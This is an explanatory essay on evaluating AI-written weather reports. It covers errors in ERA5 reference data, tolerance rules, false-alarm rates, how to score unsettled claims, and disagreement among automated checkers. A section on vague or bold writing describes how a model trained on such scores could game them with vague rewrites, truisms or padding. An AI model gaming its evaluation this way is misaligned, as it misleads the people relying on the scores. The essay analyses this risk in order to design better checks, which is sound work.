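*Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of the danger of faulty reference data. The team set out to study the mistakes of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model trained on ERA5. They started it from ERA5 every six hours from 2014 to 2016, made one six-hour forecast each time, and compared the forecast temperature near the ground with ERA5's. At 0600 UTC (9 a.m. in Ethiopia) on about 7% of dates, GraphCast was much colder than ERA5, by up to 5 °C, over an area roughly 1,000 km across centred near Addis Ababa.

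This looked like a fault in GraphCast, but the team traced it to ERA5:

1. They plotted both temperatures day by day. ERA5 jumped abruptly on the days in question, and GraphCast didn't.
2. They looked at ECMWF's operational system, which estimates the current weather in real time. Its physics-based short forecasts behaved like GraphCast, but its final estimates, called analyses, jumped like ERA5.
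3. They checked other ERA5 data for the same days. Temperatures at the ground surface and higher in the atmosphere didn't jump, and cloud, rain and humidity showed nothing unusual.
4. They examined the station reports. A cluster of Ethiopian stations often sends no reading at 0600 UTC but does send one at 0900, which is local noon.

The software that produces ERA5's temperature field accepts readings from up to three hours away and gives later readings priority over earlier ones, so it was comparing noon temperatures with a forecast for 9 a.m. It rejects any reading more than 7.5 °C from the forecast, which normally removes the noon readings. But on some days the temperature rose by less than that between 9 a.m. and noon, so the noon reading was accepted and made ERA5 too warm. Ethiopia has few stations, so each one affects a large area.

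Suppose a generated report correctly gives 16 °C for Addis Ababa at 9 a.m., but ERA5 has 21 °C. A checker with a tolerance of 2 °C would mark the claim as contradicted. If another report invented an unusually warm morning, ERA5 would support it. A checker who used station data and accepted the nearest reading within three hours could make the same mistake, even if the thermometers were accurate.

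The error could also distort a claim about a trend. It affected 8.0% of dates in 1980, 0.5% in 2000, 2.7% in 2010 and 7.2% in 2014–16. If a report claimed that unusually warm mornings had become more common in Ethiopia since 2000, ERA5 could appear to confirm it partly because the error had become more common.

### Grid averages and local extremes

Most differences between ERA5 and a weather station arise because an ERA5 value describes the average over a grid cell about 31 km wide, while the station's thermometer measures one spot. The two can therefore differ without either being wrong.

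ERA5's everyday temperatures usually differ only modestly from station measurements. Jin and colleagues compared ERA5 with thousands of stations in 2023 and found a root-mean-square error (an average that gives extra weight to large errors) within 2 °C in most regions. But ERA5 underestimated the gap between the day's high and low at about 80% of stations during June, July and August. It also had too many light winds and too few strong ones in much of the United States.

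Coasts are difficult for ERA5 because one grid cell can contain both land and sea. On 26 July 2023, the station on the Greek island of Skyros recorded 44.0 °C, while ERA5's maximum was 31.6 °C. ERA5's temperature mostly varied by less than 3 °C over a day, as it might over open water, while the station's often varied by more than 10 °C. A report that correctly described dangerous heat on Skyros would fail a check against ERA5 by a wide margin.

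Mountains cause similar errors. According to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), a review of weather data for renewable energy in the Alps, ERA5's temperature error exceeds 3 °C in valleys, and its peaks for the 2003 heatwave are 2–4 °C too low there. ERA5 also underestimates strong winds. Its winds exceed a certain speed 1% of the time, while measured winds exceed that same speed 10% of the time. Part of the temperature error arises because ERA5's mountains are smoother than real ones, which puts the ground at the wrong height. If the model's ground is 800 m above a valley town, the adjustment that ECMWF uses for station readings, 4.5 °C per kilometre, gives a correction of 3.6 °C. A checker should make this correction before comparing temperatures.

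Rainfall is harder still, since a shower can soak one village and miss the next. Suppose a thunderstorm drops 60 mm on 5% of a grid cell and leaves the rest dry. The cell's average of 3 mm is correct, but it describes neither the soaked area nor the dry one. *Bridging the scale gap* (Pillosu, Hewson and colleagues, 2026) compared ERA5 and other modelled rainfall with 20 years of gauge readings from around the world. The models underestimated extreme totals, although finer grids generally did better. The paper also tested a version of ERA5 that statistically estimates the range of rainfall at individual points within a cell. This version was much closer to the gauges in many regions, though not in very mountainous ones such as the Andes.

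Gridded data represent small storms poorly because a grid needs several cells to represent a feature. Christensen and colleagues estimate ERA5's effective resolution at about 250 km, far larger than a thunderstorm. Even the pressure drop at the centre of a typhoon can be too sharp for ERA5 to capture fully. When Typhoon Talim reached Zhanjiang, China, in July 2023, the pressure at the station fell to about 976 hPa, roughly 10 hPa lower than in ERA5.

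ECMWF warns that, a few times a year, an instability in ERA5's analysis produces impossible surface winds of up to about 300 m/s. Since February 2020, the system has replaced any wind component above 50 m/s with a value from a related field that is usually free of the problem. For Hurricane Ivan in 2004, the same substitution would reduce the strongest north–south component from 53 to 29 m/s. ECMWF considers the lower value more realistic for a 31 km grid, although Ivan's peak winds were around 70 m/s. A checker can easily reject 300 m/s but might accept 29 m/s without question because it is a plausible wind speed.

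ERA5's successor, ERA6, should narrow some of these gaps with its 14 km grid. Hersbach and colleagues report a peak gust of 38.7 m/s for Storm Egon in ERA6, much closer to the observed 40.6 m/s than ERA5's figure. But they don't expect to publish the first data until late 2027, so checkers will have to use ERA5 for now.

### Faults in stations and archives

ERA5 can be 12 °C off, and weather stations are the better choice for checking a city's temperature or a gust at an airport. But South America, central Africa and the Tibetan Plateau have very few stations, and many stations report only every three or six hours, so they can miss the day's peak.

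Instruments also fail. Jin and colleagues found a station whose humidity readings were wrong from May to December 2023, and another where only 15% of the pressure readings looked right. Rain gauges can miss some of the rain, and a blocked funnel can make a wet day look dry. Pillosu and colleagues also looked for clusters of daily totals at 300, 310 and 320 mm, which suggest errors in encoding or transmitting the data.

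Cleaning the observational data can make it depend on ERA5 again. When a station's readings fall into separate clusters, the WeatherReal software treats the cluster closest to ERA5 as normal. At Zhanjiang, the correct pressure reading during a typhoon was so far from ERA5 that one test treated it as an error, and the team had to add a rule to restore such readings. Pillosu and colleagues avoided this problem by screening their gauges against a separate dataset built from rain gauges.

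The archive can also change. ECMWF (2021) told users that faulty snow measurements from Central Asia had affected the preliminary ERA5 data for the last months of that year. Snow depth and soil moisture would differ in a few areas of the final version, as would temperatures to a lesser extent. A verdict based on preliminary data may therefore need rechecking against the final version.

Automated checkers also rarely read notices about faulty data. In ECMWF's *Issue affecting some parameters from the ERA5 post-processed daily statistics*, the support team announces that it has removed some faulty daily data from the download form. The data remained available through the API, the interface that programs use, so an automated checker could still have downloaded them.

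### Checking a report against the data behind it

Yu and colleagues' agent writes its reports from ERA5 data, so checking them against ERA5 can't catch any error that they copied from it.

The same problem can be harder to notice when a report relies on a weather model trained on ERA5. Jin and colleagues examined forecasts for the hot day on Skyros from Aurora, an AI model trained largely on datasets such as ERA5, and from ECMWF's physics-based model. Across southeastern Europe, the errors in both forecasts closely resembled ERA5's. If a language model had used either forecast to write that Skyros would reach the low 30s, the claim would have matched ERA5, even though the thermometer read 44 °C that day.

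An early comparison suggested that checking a model against the data it was trained on could make it look better than it was. Ramavajjala and Mitra (2023), in *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction*, compared FourCastNet, an AI model trained on ERA5, with ECMWF's physics-based model. FourCastNet was more accurate when they used ERA5 as the truth, but the two models were almost equally accurate against station readings. However, they also gave FourCastNet coarser starting data for the station test, to imitate real forecasting conditions, which may explain part of the change.

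The choice of reference can still determine which model scores best. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that a version of the AI model GenCast trained on ERA5 beat ECMWF's physics-based forecasts of extreme heat when ERA5 was the reference. Against ECMWF's operational analysis, the GenCast version was the worst model they tested. WeatherNext 2, which was trained partly on that analysis, clearly did best against it but had mixed results against ERA5. WeatherNext 2 also beat the physics-based forecasts at 5,778 weather stations, so its advantage didn't come only from being checked against data it had learned from. AFDBench's reports come from WeatherNext 2, so checking them against the operational analysis would be circular.

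A model doesn't necessarily copy every error in its training data. Over Ethiopia, GraphCast mostly didn't reproduce the false warm mornings in ERA5, and its forecasts for that hour were only about 0.14 °C too warm on normal days. A report based on GraphCast could therefore have been right on mornings when ERA5 was wrong.

*Observation-based verification of AI weather prediction models* (Wahl, 2026) proposes comparing the model and the reanalysis with observations from the same stations. A model with larger errors than the reanalysis may have learned it poorly, while one with smaller errors may have information from another source.

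The best protection is to use measurements that weren't used to produce the report. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) scores its forecasts at airport stations that its developers left out of training. *HealDA* (2026) describes an AI system that learned to imitate ERA5's analyses. To test it, the developers ran six-hour forecasts from its analyses and from ERA5's, then compared both with readings from those six hours that the analyses hadn't used. A faulty thermometer will still be faulty six hours later, though, so these readings aren't completely independent of the analyses.

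### Setting the tolerance

A tolerance has to allow for both the wording of the claim and the likely error in the data. For the claim that Boston will reach the mid 60s, the wording covers 63 to 67 °F. If $\sigma$ is the typical error of the reference, the checker could call the claim contradicted only if the reference value $r$ is more than $2\sigma$ outside that range:

$$r < 63 - 2\sigma \quad \text{or} \quad r > 67 + 2\sigma$$

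If $\sigma$ is 0.5 °F for the airport thermometer, the limits are 62 and 68 °F. For ERA5, an error of 2 °C (3.6 °F) gives limits of about 56 and 74 °F. An airport reading of 71 °F therefore contradicts the claim, but the same value from ERA5 is inconclusive. An ERA5 value of 65 °F also supports the claim less strongly than an airport reading would, because the true high could easily have been 69 °F. ERA5 can therefore rule out a large error in the report but can't firmly confirm "mid 60s".

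If the errors follow a bell curve, this rule will wrongly flag at most about 2% of true claims. The errors over Ethiopia don't follow one, because the data are fine on most mornings and several degrees off on the rest.

A checker who doesn't know $\sigma$ could borrow the limits that Jin and colleagues use to score forecasts:

| Quantity | Accurate if within | Large error if beyond |
|---|---|---|
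| Temperature | 1.7 °C | 5.6 °C |
| Wind speed | 1 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Sea-level pressure | 2 hPa | 5 hPa |

The temperature limits are 3 °F and 10 °F, as in AFDBench. For a claim that gives a single number, the checker could treat a difference within the smaller limit as support, treat one beyond the larger limit as a contradiction, and give no verdict in between. The correct report from Addis Ababa, 5 °C below ERA5, would then get no verdict instead of a false contradiction. But correct reports of 44 °C on Skyros and 976 hPa at Zhanjiang would still fail, so fixed limits aren't safe for extremes.

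ERA5 includes an estimate of its own uncertainty, based on the spread among ten lower-resolution versions. Christensen and colleagues recommend using this estimate more. They estimated ERA5's error at Addis Ababa by comparing it with GraphCast, since the true temperature is unknown, and the spread tended to be larger when the error was larger. But the spread was much too small to use as a tolerance. It was about half the size of the error overall, and for the group of dates with the largest errors, it was 0.5 °C when the error was about 3 °C. A large spread is a good reason to look for a second source, but ERA5 can still be wrong when the spread is small.

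### When datasets disagree

A second dataset is most useful for hard cases and for claims that depend on crossing a threshold. Claims of record temperatures are the extreme example, because a difference of 0.1 °C can determine whether a record was set.

Wessel and colleagues counted heat records over land in 2022 in both ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded ERA5's highest value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. ERA5 had 622,799 records and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. So if a report claims such a record and it appears in ERA5, there is only about a 51% chance that it also appears in the operational analysis.

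Some of the disagreement comes from applying ERA5's thresholds to a dataset that is slightly warmer in some regions and colder in others. Many unmatched records were also close to each other in place and time. A claim of record heat in northern Spain this week is therefore safer to check than a claim of a record in one mountain town at noon.

*WP-MIP* (2026), a project that compares weather models, scores each model against several analyses separately and gives every analysis equal weight. A checker could compare a single claim with several datasets in the same way. If all the datasets contradict the claim, the checker can mark it as false. If the datasets disagree, the checker should withhold the verdict and list the values, unless they have a good reason to trust one dataset more. For instance, a working thermometer in the town should count for more than two grid averages.

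The number of datasets that agree matters only if their errors are independent. ERA5 and the operational analysis both come from ECMWF, and both have the false warm mornings over Ethiopia, so their agreement there isn't evidence that the mornings were warm. In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) call for tests against actual observations and a wider range of reanalyses. They say that NOAA's 20th Century Reanalysis and NASA's IMERG rainfall data appear to be underused. They also caution that interpreting raw observations properly takes expertise, which an automated checker may lack.

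### How false alarms add up

Even a small rate of wrong verdicts matters when most claims are true. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of reports contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. The checker catches 90% of the false claims but, because of errors in the reference data, also flags 10% of the true ones. It then flags 45 false claims and 95 true ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged claims are true.

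| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Total** | **140** | **860** | **1,000** |

Only 45 of the 140 flags are right, or 32%. A developer who deleted every flagged sentence would remove about two true claims for each false one. In general, if $p$ is the share of claims that are false, $c$ the share of false claims that the checker catches, and $w$ the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, then

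$$\text{Share of flags that are right} = \frac{cp}{cp + w(1 - p)}$$

Reducing $w$ from 10% to 2% would leave 19 false alarms, and 70% of the flags would be correct. With $w$ still at 10%, detecting every false claim would add only five correct flags and raise the share of flags that are correct from 32% to 34%. For a checker like this one, better reference data and a sensible tolerance would therefore help more than a more aggressive search for errors.

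The false alarms also make the reports look worse than they are. Someone who counted flags would conclude that 14% of the claims were false, when the true figure is 5%. If the checker's own error rates are known from a sample that experts have verified, a simple correction recovers it:

$$p = \frac{0.14 - w}{c - w} = \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

Wessel and colleagues use a related correction for their forecast scores, treating the disagreement between ERA5 and the operational analysis as random misclassification. The correction works for averages over many cases, but it can't identify which of the 140 flags are wrong.

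A checker can avoid many false alarms by flagging a claim only when a second dataset also contradicts it. If the second dataset has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both will contradict about 40 of the 50 false claims and only 9 or 10 of the 950 true ones, so about 81% of the flags will be right. If the two datasets contain exactly the same errors, 95 of the 140 flags will still be wrong.

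## How to treat claims that no available data can settle

A checker may have to withhold a verdict when two good datasets disagree, or when a report contains a phrase too vague to test, a forecast for a day that hasn't happened yet, or an opinion about which computer forecast to trust. All of these are unverifiable for now, but they need different treatment.

### Why a claim stays unsettled

| Reason | Example | Remedy |
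|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Some areas will see unsettled weather | Rewrite it with a place, a time and a quantity |
| No measurement | Hail fell on an empty stretch of Wyoming at 3 a.m. | Look for other data, such as radar |
| Data too coarse | The harbour was 4 °C cooler than the city centre | Find finer data, such as readings from two stations |
| Forecast not yet due | A cold front will cross Ohio on Friday | Wait until Saturday |
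| Missing definition | The "storm potential score" (a made-up name) is 7 | Ask for the definition, and delete the claim if nobody has one |
| Judgement | The European forecast looks more reliable than the American one today | Send it to a forecaster |

Rewriting works only before publication, since a benchmark has to score the text as it stands. A model told to make "unsettled weather" more precise may invent a rainfall total, so any number it adds has to come from the forecast data.

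Other data may support only a weaker claim. Radar can detect hail inside a storm but can't always show that it reached the ground, so the Wyoming sentence might have to become "radar showed signs of hail". For some causal claims, such as the one about the Kansas heatwave, no instrument could make the missing measurement.

Most forecasts can be settled by waiting for the outcome, but not all. If a report gives Columbus a 30% chance of rain on Friday, neither rain nor dry weather that day would contradict it. The checker has to collect many 30% forecasts and see whether it rained on about 30% of the days they covered.

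When a forecaster judges whether the European or the American forecast looks better on the evidence available, the weather that follows shows which forecast was closer, but not whether the judgement was sound. Another forecaster can review the reasoning behind it. Since experts often disagree about weather claims, it is worth asking at least two and publishing both answers.

A claim that nobody can check may still matter, so deleting it should usually be the last resort. For example, a report should keep a warning that a valley could flood even if the valley has no rain gauge, and it can give the basis for the warning, such as heavy rain on radar upstream.

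### One report, three error rates

Suppose a report makes 40 claims. The data support 24 and contradict 4, and the other 12 remain unsettled. With $S$, $C$ and $U$ for those three numbers, the error rate depends on what the checker does with $U$:

| Treatment of unsettled claims | Formula | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | $(C + U)/(S + C + U)$ | 16/40 = 40% |
| Leave them out of the score | $C/(S + C)$ | 4/28 = 14% |
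| Report them separately | $C/(S + C + U)$ | 4/40 = 10%, with 30% unsettled |

The best reason to count an uncheckable claim as an error is that the writer should have grounds for every statement. A reader of a public forecast can't tell an invented front from a real one that nobody measured, and marking a model down for both discourages invention. But the checker may lack data that the writer had, and would then count a well-founded claim as an error.

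The best reason to leave out unsettled claims is that missing data aren't evidence of a mistake. Central Africa has far fewer weather stations than Germany, so counting these claims as errors would make reports on central Africa look worse even if they were equally accurate. The Zephyrus discussion score leaves neutral claims out of its precision for a similar reason.

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, also keep unsettled claims out of their error count. They had coding agents rebuild 51 machine-learning papers from short summaries and the original tables and figures. Models then sorted the claims in each rebuilt paper into supported, neutral and contradictory, and only major contradictions counted as hallucinations. Codex with GPT-5.4 averaged 3.0 hallucinations per paper, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 10.4. The team checked 97 of the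 flagged claims by hand and judged 96% to be real errors. They didn't measure how many errors the method missed, and an invented detail that doesn't contradict the original paper could pass as neutral.

Reporting unsettled claims separately shows how much the checker doesn't know. The report's real error rate is 10% if all 12 unsettled claims are true and 40% if they are all false. The 14% figure is right only if unsettled claims are false as often as settled ones, and there is little reason to expect that, since a model may fabricate claims more often where data are scarce.

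Reports can't always be ranked when their error rates are given as ranges. If a second report of 40 claims has 6 contradicted and 2 unsettled, its real error rate is between 15% and 20%, which could be better or worse than the first report's. This is inconvenient for a leaderboard, but a single number would hide the uncertainty.

The choice can reverse the result of a real comparison. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, tested two systems that answered questions about 24 research papers. One retrieved passages from the papers, and the other browsed a wiki a model had compiled from them. GPT-5.4 judged whether each claim followed from the source the answer cited, but some claims cited no source.

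| Treatment of claims without a citation | Unsupported, passage retrieval | Unsupported, wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as unsupported | 22.7% | 29.1% |
| Leave them out | 12.1% | 7.1% |

The wiki system left 24% of its claims without a citation and the retrieval system left 12%, so the wiki system looks worse than the retrieval system under one rule and better under the other. Cochran gives both sets of figures, which lets readers see how much the comparison depends on the rule.

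### How vague or bold writing changes the score

A developer who trains a model on any of these scores may teach it to exploit the rule. The table applies four changes to the 40-claim report, none of which makes it more useful:

| Change | Count as errors | Leave out | Contradicted share | Unsettled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 14% | 10% | 30% |
| Make the 4 contradicted claims too vague to test | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
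| Make the 12 unsettled claims so broad that they must be true | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Add 20 bold claims that nobody can test | 60% | 14% | 7% | 53% |
| Add 20 easy true claims | 27% | 8% | 7% | 20% |

Leaving out unsettled claims rewards a writer for replacing "Wichita will reach 41 °C" with "it will be hot in places", and it doesn't penalize bold invention. Counting them as errors prevents both but rewards sentences such as "temperatures will vary across the region", which can't be wrong. Scoring a report only by its share of contradicted claims is the easiest method to game, since adding 20 untestable claims about the causes of a storm would lower that share from 10% to 7%.

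Publishing the share of claims that no available data can settle exposes both vague rewrites and bold additions, because each raises that share. It can't expose broad truisms or padding, but comparing the report with an expert's discussion can, because the expert will have named the places and features that a padded report leaves out.

The score also depends on how the checker divides the text. In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) points out that two models can split the same passage into different numbers of claims and so give it different scores. If a program split the 24 supported claims into 48 smaller ones, the error rate excluding unsettled claims would fall from 14% to 8%, although the report hadn't changed. Huang also warns that repeatedly paraphrasing true claims can inflate the count of supported ones, and proposes checking that the split covers the whole passage, adds nothing and doesn't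 repeat itself.

### What published research can add

When no measurement exists, a published paper may still supply a missing definition or show that a proposed mechanism is real. Two competitions have tested how well software can compare claims with scientific abstracts.

*Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content* (Li, Palfi and colleagues at the publisher Elsevier, 2025) describes SciHal, a shared task that used an AI research assistant's answers to 500 questions from real users in five fields, including environmental science and engineering. For each question, the assistant retrieved 20 abstracts and wrote an answer from them. The organisers then split the answers into claims and had a language model alter 75% of the claims to introduce errors.

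Competitors had to give each claim one of three labels, or one of eight in a harder version. The examples below are made up and based on an imaginary abstract, which reports that dry soil raised afternoon temperatures in Kansas by 2 °C. The shares are for the 3,592 training claims that Cao, Yu and Subbalakshmi (2025) used in *Detecting Hallucinations in Scientific Claims*.

| Three labels | Eight labels | Share | Example |
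|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | 37.1% | Dry soil made Kansas afternoons warmer |
| Contradiction | Opposite meaning | 17.4% | Dry soil made them cooler |
| Contradiction | Misrepresentation | 11.0% | Dry soil was the main cause of the heat |
| Contradiction | Entity error | 4.8% | Dry soil raised temperatures in Nebraska by 2 °C |
| Contradiction | Numeric error | 3.2% | Dry soil raised temperatures by 4 °C |
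| Contradiction | Missing information | 1.6% | Unclear |
| Unverifiable | Related but unverifiable | 20.5% | Dry soil also made fires more likely |
| Unverifiable | Unrelated and unverifiable | 4.2% | Fog closed Boston's airport |

The "missing information" row has no example because the competitors couldn't work out exactly what the label meant. Cao and colleagues found it very hard to distinguish from "related but unverifiable", and the organisers didn't answer their request for a definition. The difference matters because the counts show that one label belongs to contradiction and the other to unverifiable. *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection* (Schopf, Vladika and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a claim contained something the abstract didn't mention, the experts sometimes marked it as a contradiction and sometimes as unverifiable, even in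 nearly identical cases.

Schopf and colleagues won the three-label version with an F1 of 0.60, using small models trained for the task. Given only instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.43 and DeepSeek-R1 0.49. Newer models would probably do better, although inconsistent labels limit how high any model can score. The test was also deliberately hard, since it contained only claims on which an expert and a language model had initially disagreed.

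Unverifiable claims were the hardest to recognise. In one set-up that Cao and colleagues analysed, a Llama model correctly identified 86% of the supported claims but only 24% of the unverifiable ones. Splitting claims into smaller parts lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.49 to 0.44, because the model rejected a whole claim over one unsupported detail, while the experts often accepted such a claim if its general meaning was right.

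*ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar competition, held in January and February 2026, that used climate claims from social media, not AI-written reports. For each claim, a system had to find five relevant abstracts and decide whether each one supported the claim, refuted it or didn't contain enough information. The dataset has 958 claims and 4,927 claim-abstract pairs. In the test set, 47% of the pairs had the label "not enough information", so an abstract on the right subject often can't settle a claim.

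Failing to find a paper is weak evidence that none exists. The best system, which used gpt-oss-120b for its verdicts, reached an F1 of 0.740 and found 44% of the relevant abstracts. The 44% understates how well it searched, because the test claims had about six relevant abstracts each and a system could return only five. It may also have found good abstracts that nobody had labelled. Still, no system found the relevant abstract for a claim that NOAA had adjusted past temperatures to look colder, possibly because the abstract used different words from the claim.

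The most worrying error was treating insufficient evidence as support. The best system did this for 27% of the pairs labelled "not enough information", and a system using GPT-4o-mini did it for 48%. At those rates, a checker would wrongly mark between three and six of the 12 unsettled claims in the 40-claim report as supported.

Some claims can't be checked this way at all. The systems were best at refuting claims that the effects of climate change are harmless, and worst with claims that climate policies won't work or that climate science is unreliable. Abu Ahmad and colleagues explain that the policy claims are mostly about values or economics, and that it's hard to use an abstract to refute someone who rejects the science behind it. They suggest sending such claims to a person. A forecaster's opinion about which model to trust also needs to go to a person.

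### A general mechanism and a particular case

A paper can show that a mechanism exists without showing that it operated on a particular day. Suppose a report attributes Tuesday's snow in Buffalo, New York, to Lake Erie. Plenty of research describes how cold air picks up heat and moisture as it crosses a warmer lake, then drops snow on the far shore. A checker who finds such a paper might mark the claim as supported, even though on Tuesday the lake may have been frozen, the wind may have blown from the land, or a large storm may have brought the snow.

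Suppose a report says that Lake Erie caused Tuesday's snow in Buffalo and cites a paper written before Tuesday. The literature supports the general claim that the lake can cause snow in Buffalo, but the earlier paper can't contain evidence about Tuesday. The checker should therefore separate the general claim from the claim about Tuesday's snow, which needs data from that day.

The paper is still useful because it describes the conditions that the mechanism requires. The checker can look for open water much warmer than the air above it, wind blowing along the lake towards Buffalo, and narrow bands of snow on radar. If all three were present, the explanation is plausible but not proven. A study of the same snowfall would be better evidence than papers on lakes in general.

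### When automatic checkers disagree

Two checkers can reach different verdicts from the same evidence. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes answers from Reddit users' comments. They used two models to check 2,000 claims against those comments. MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims against text, labeled 28.8% of the claims unsupported, while GPT-4o-mini labeled 11.0% unsupported.

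Both models rejected 8.7% of the claims, and at least one of them rejected 31.1%. Goyal and colleagues don't treat either model as correct. They suggest that heavy paraphrasing and evidence spread across several comments make this kind of checking difficult. Both models found the most unsupported claims in answers about finance, so a ranking of topics may be more reliable than the percentages.

The same checker can also give different verdicts on the same claim. When Cochran sent GPT-5.4 the same requests again, it changed 24 of 241 verdicts (10%) for the wiki system and 19 of 132 (14%) for the retrieval system. At those rates, four to six verdicts would change in a report of 40 claims, at least as many as the four contradicted claims in the example.

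Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Cochran's program had cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters before sending it to GPT-5.4. Restoring the full passages changed 43% of the verdicts for the retrieval system and raised the share of "supported" verdicts from 18.9% to 53.8%. Much of the evidence that seemed to be missing was in text the checker never received. Running the faulty program again couldn't have revealed the error, because it would have cut the passages the same way each time.

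Comparing GPT-5.4's verdicts with those of two human annotators did reveal the problem. The annotators agreed with each other on 94 of 100 claims, but GPT-5.4's original verdicts matched one annotator's on only 54 and the other's on only 50. After the correction, they matched on 69 and 65. In nearly all the remaining disagreements, the annotators considered a claim supported and GPT-5.4 called it only partly supported.

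These percentages don't show how much verdicts on weather reports vary, because neither study is about physical science. Reddit Answers was giving advice on subjects such as money and health. Eight of Cochran's 24 papers were on climate, but GPT-5.4 compared claims with text, not with measurements. The three model judges that Yu and colleagues compared differed widely on weather claims, so the problem probably extends to weather reports. Comparing a temperature with a fixed archive avoids this variation, unless a language model has to extract or interpret the claim first.

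### What a check should publish

A useful check should give readers enough information to apply a different scoring rule or repeat a disputed test. For the 40-claim report, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | 24 supported, 4 contradicted, 12 unsettled |
| Coverage (share of claims with a firm verdict) | 28 of 40, or 70% |
| Possible error rate | 10% to 40%, if the firm verdicts are right |
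| Tests | The dataset and version, place, time, threshold, tolerance and code for each claim |
| Reasons for withheld verdicts | 3 vague phrases, 3 forecasts not yet due, 2 judgements, 2 without measurements, 1 with data too coarse, 1 without a definition |
| Checker | The model and version, the method of splitting claims, the share of verdicts that changed on a rerun, and agreement with people on a sample |

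Checkers should also report coverage separately for each type of claim. A checker could settle every temperature claim but hardly any claims about fronts and still report 70% coverage overall. Readers might then trust the claims about fronts as much as those about temperature.

The record should include a date for checking the forecasts. If two of the three turn out right and one wrong, the totals become 26 supported, 5 contradicted and 9 unsettled. Coverage rises to about 78%, and the range of possible error rates narrows to 12.5–35%.
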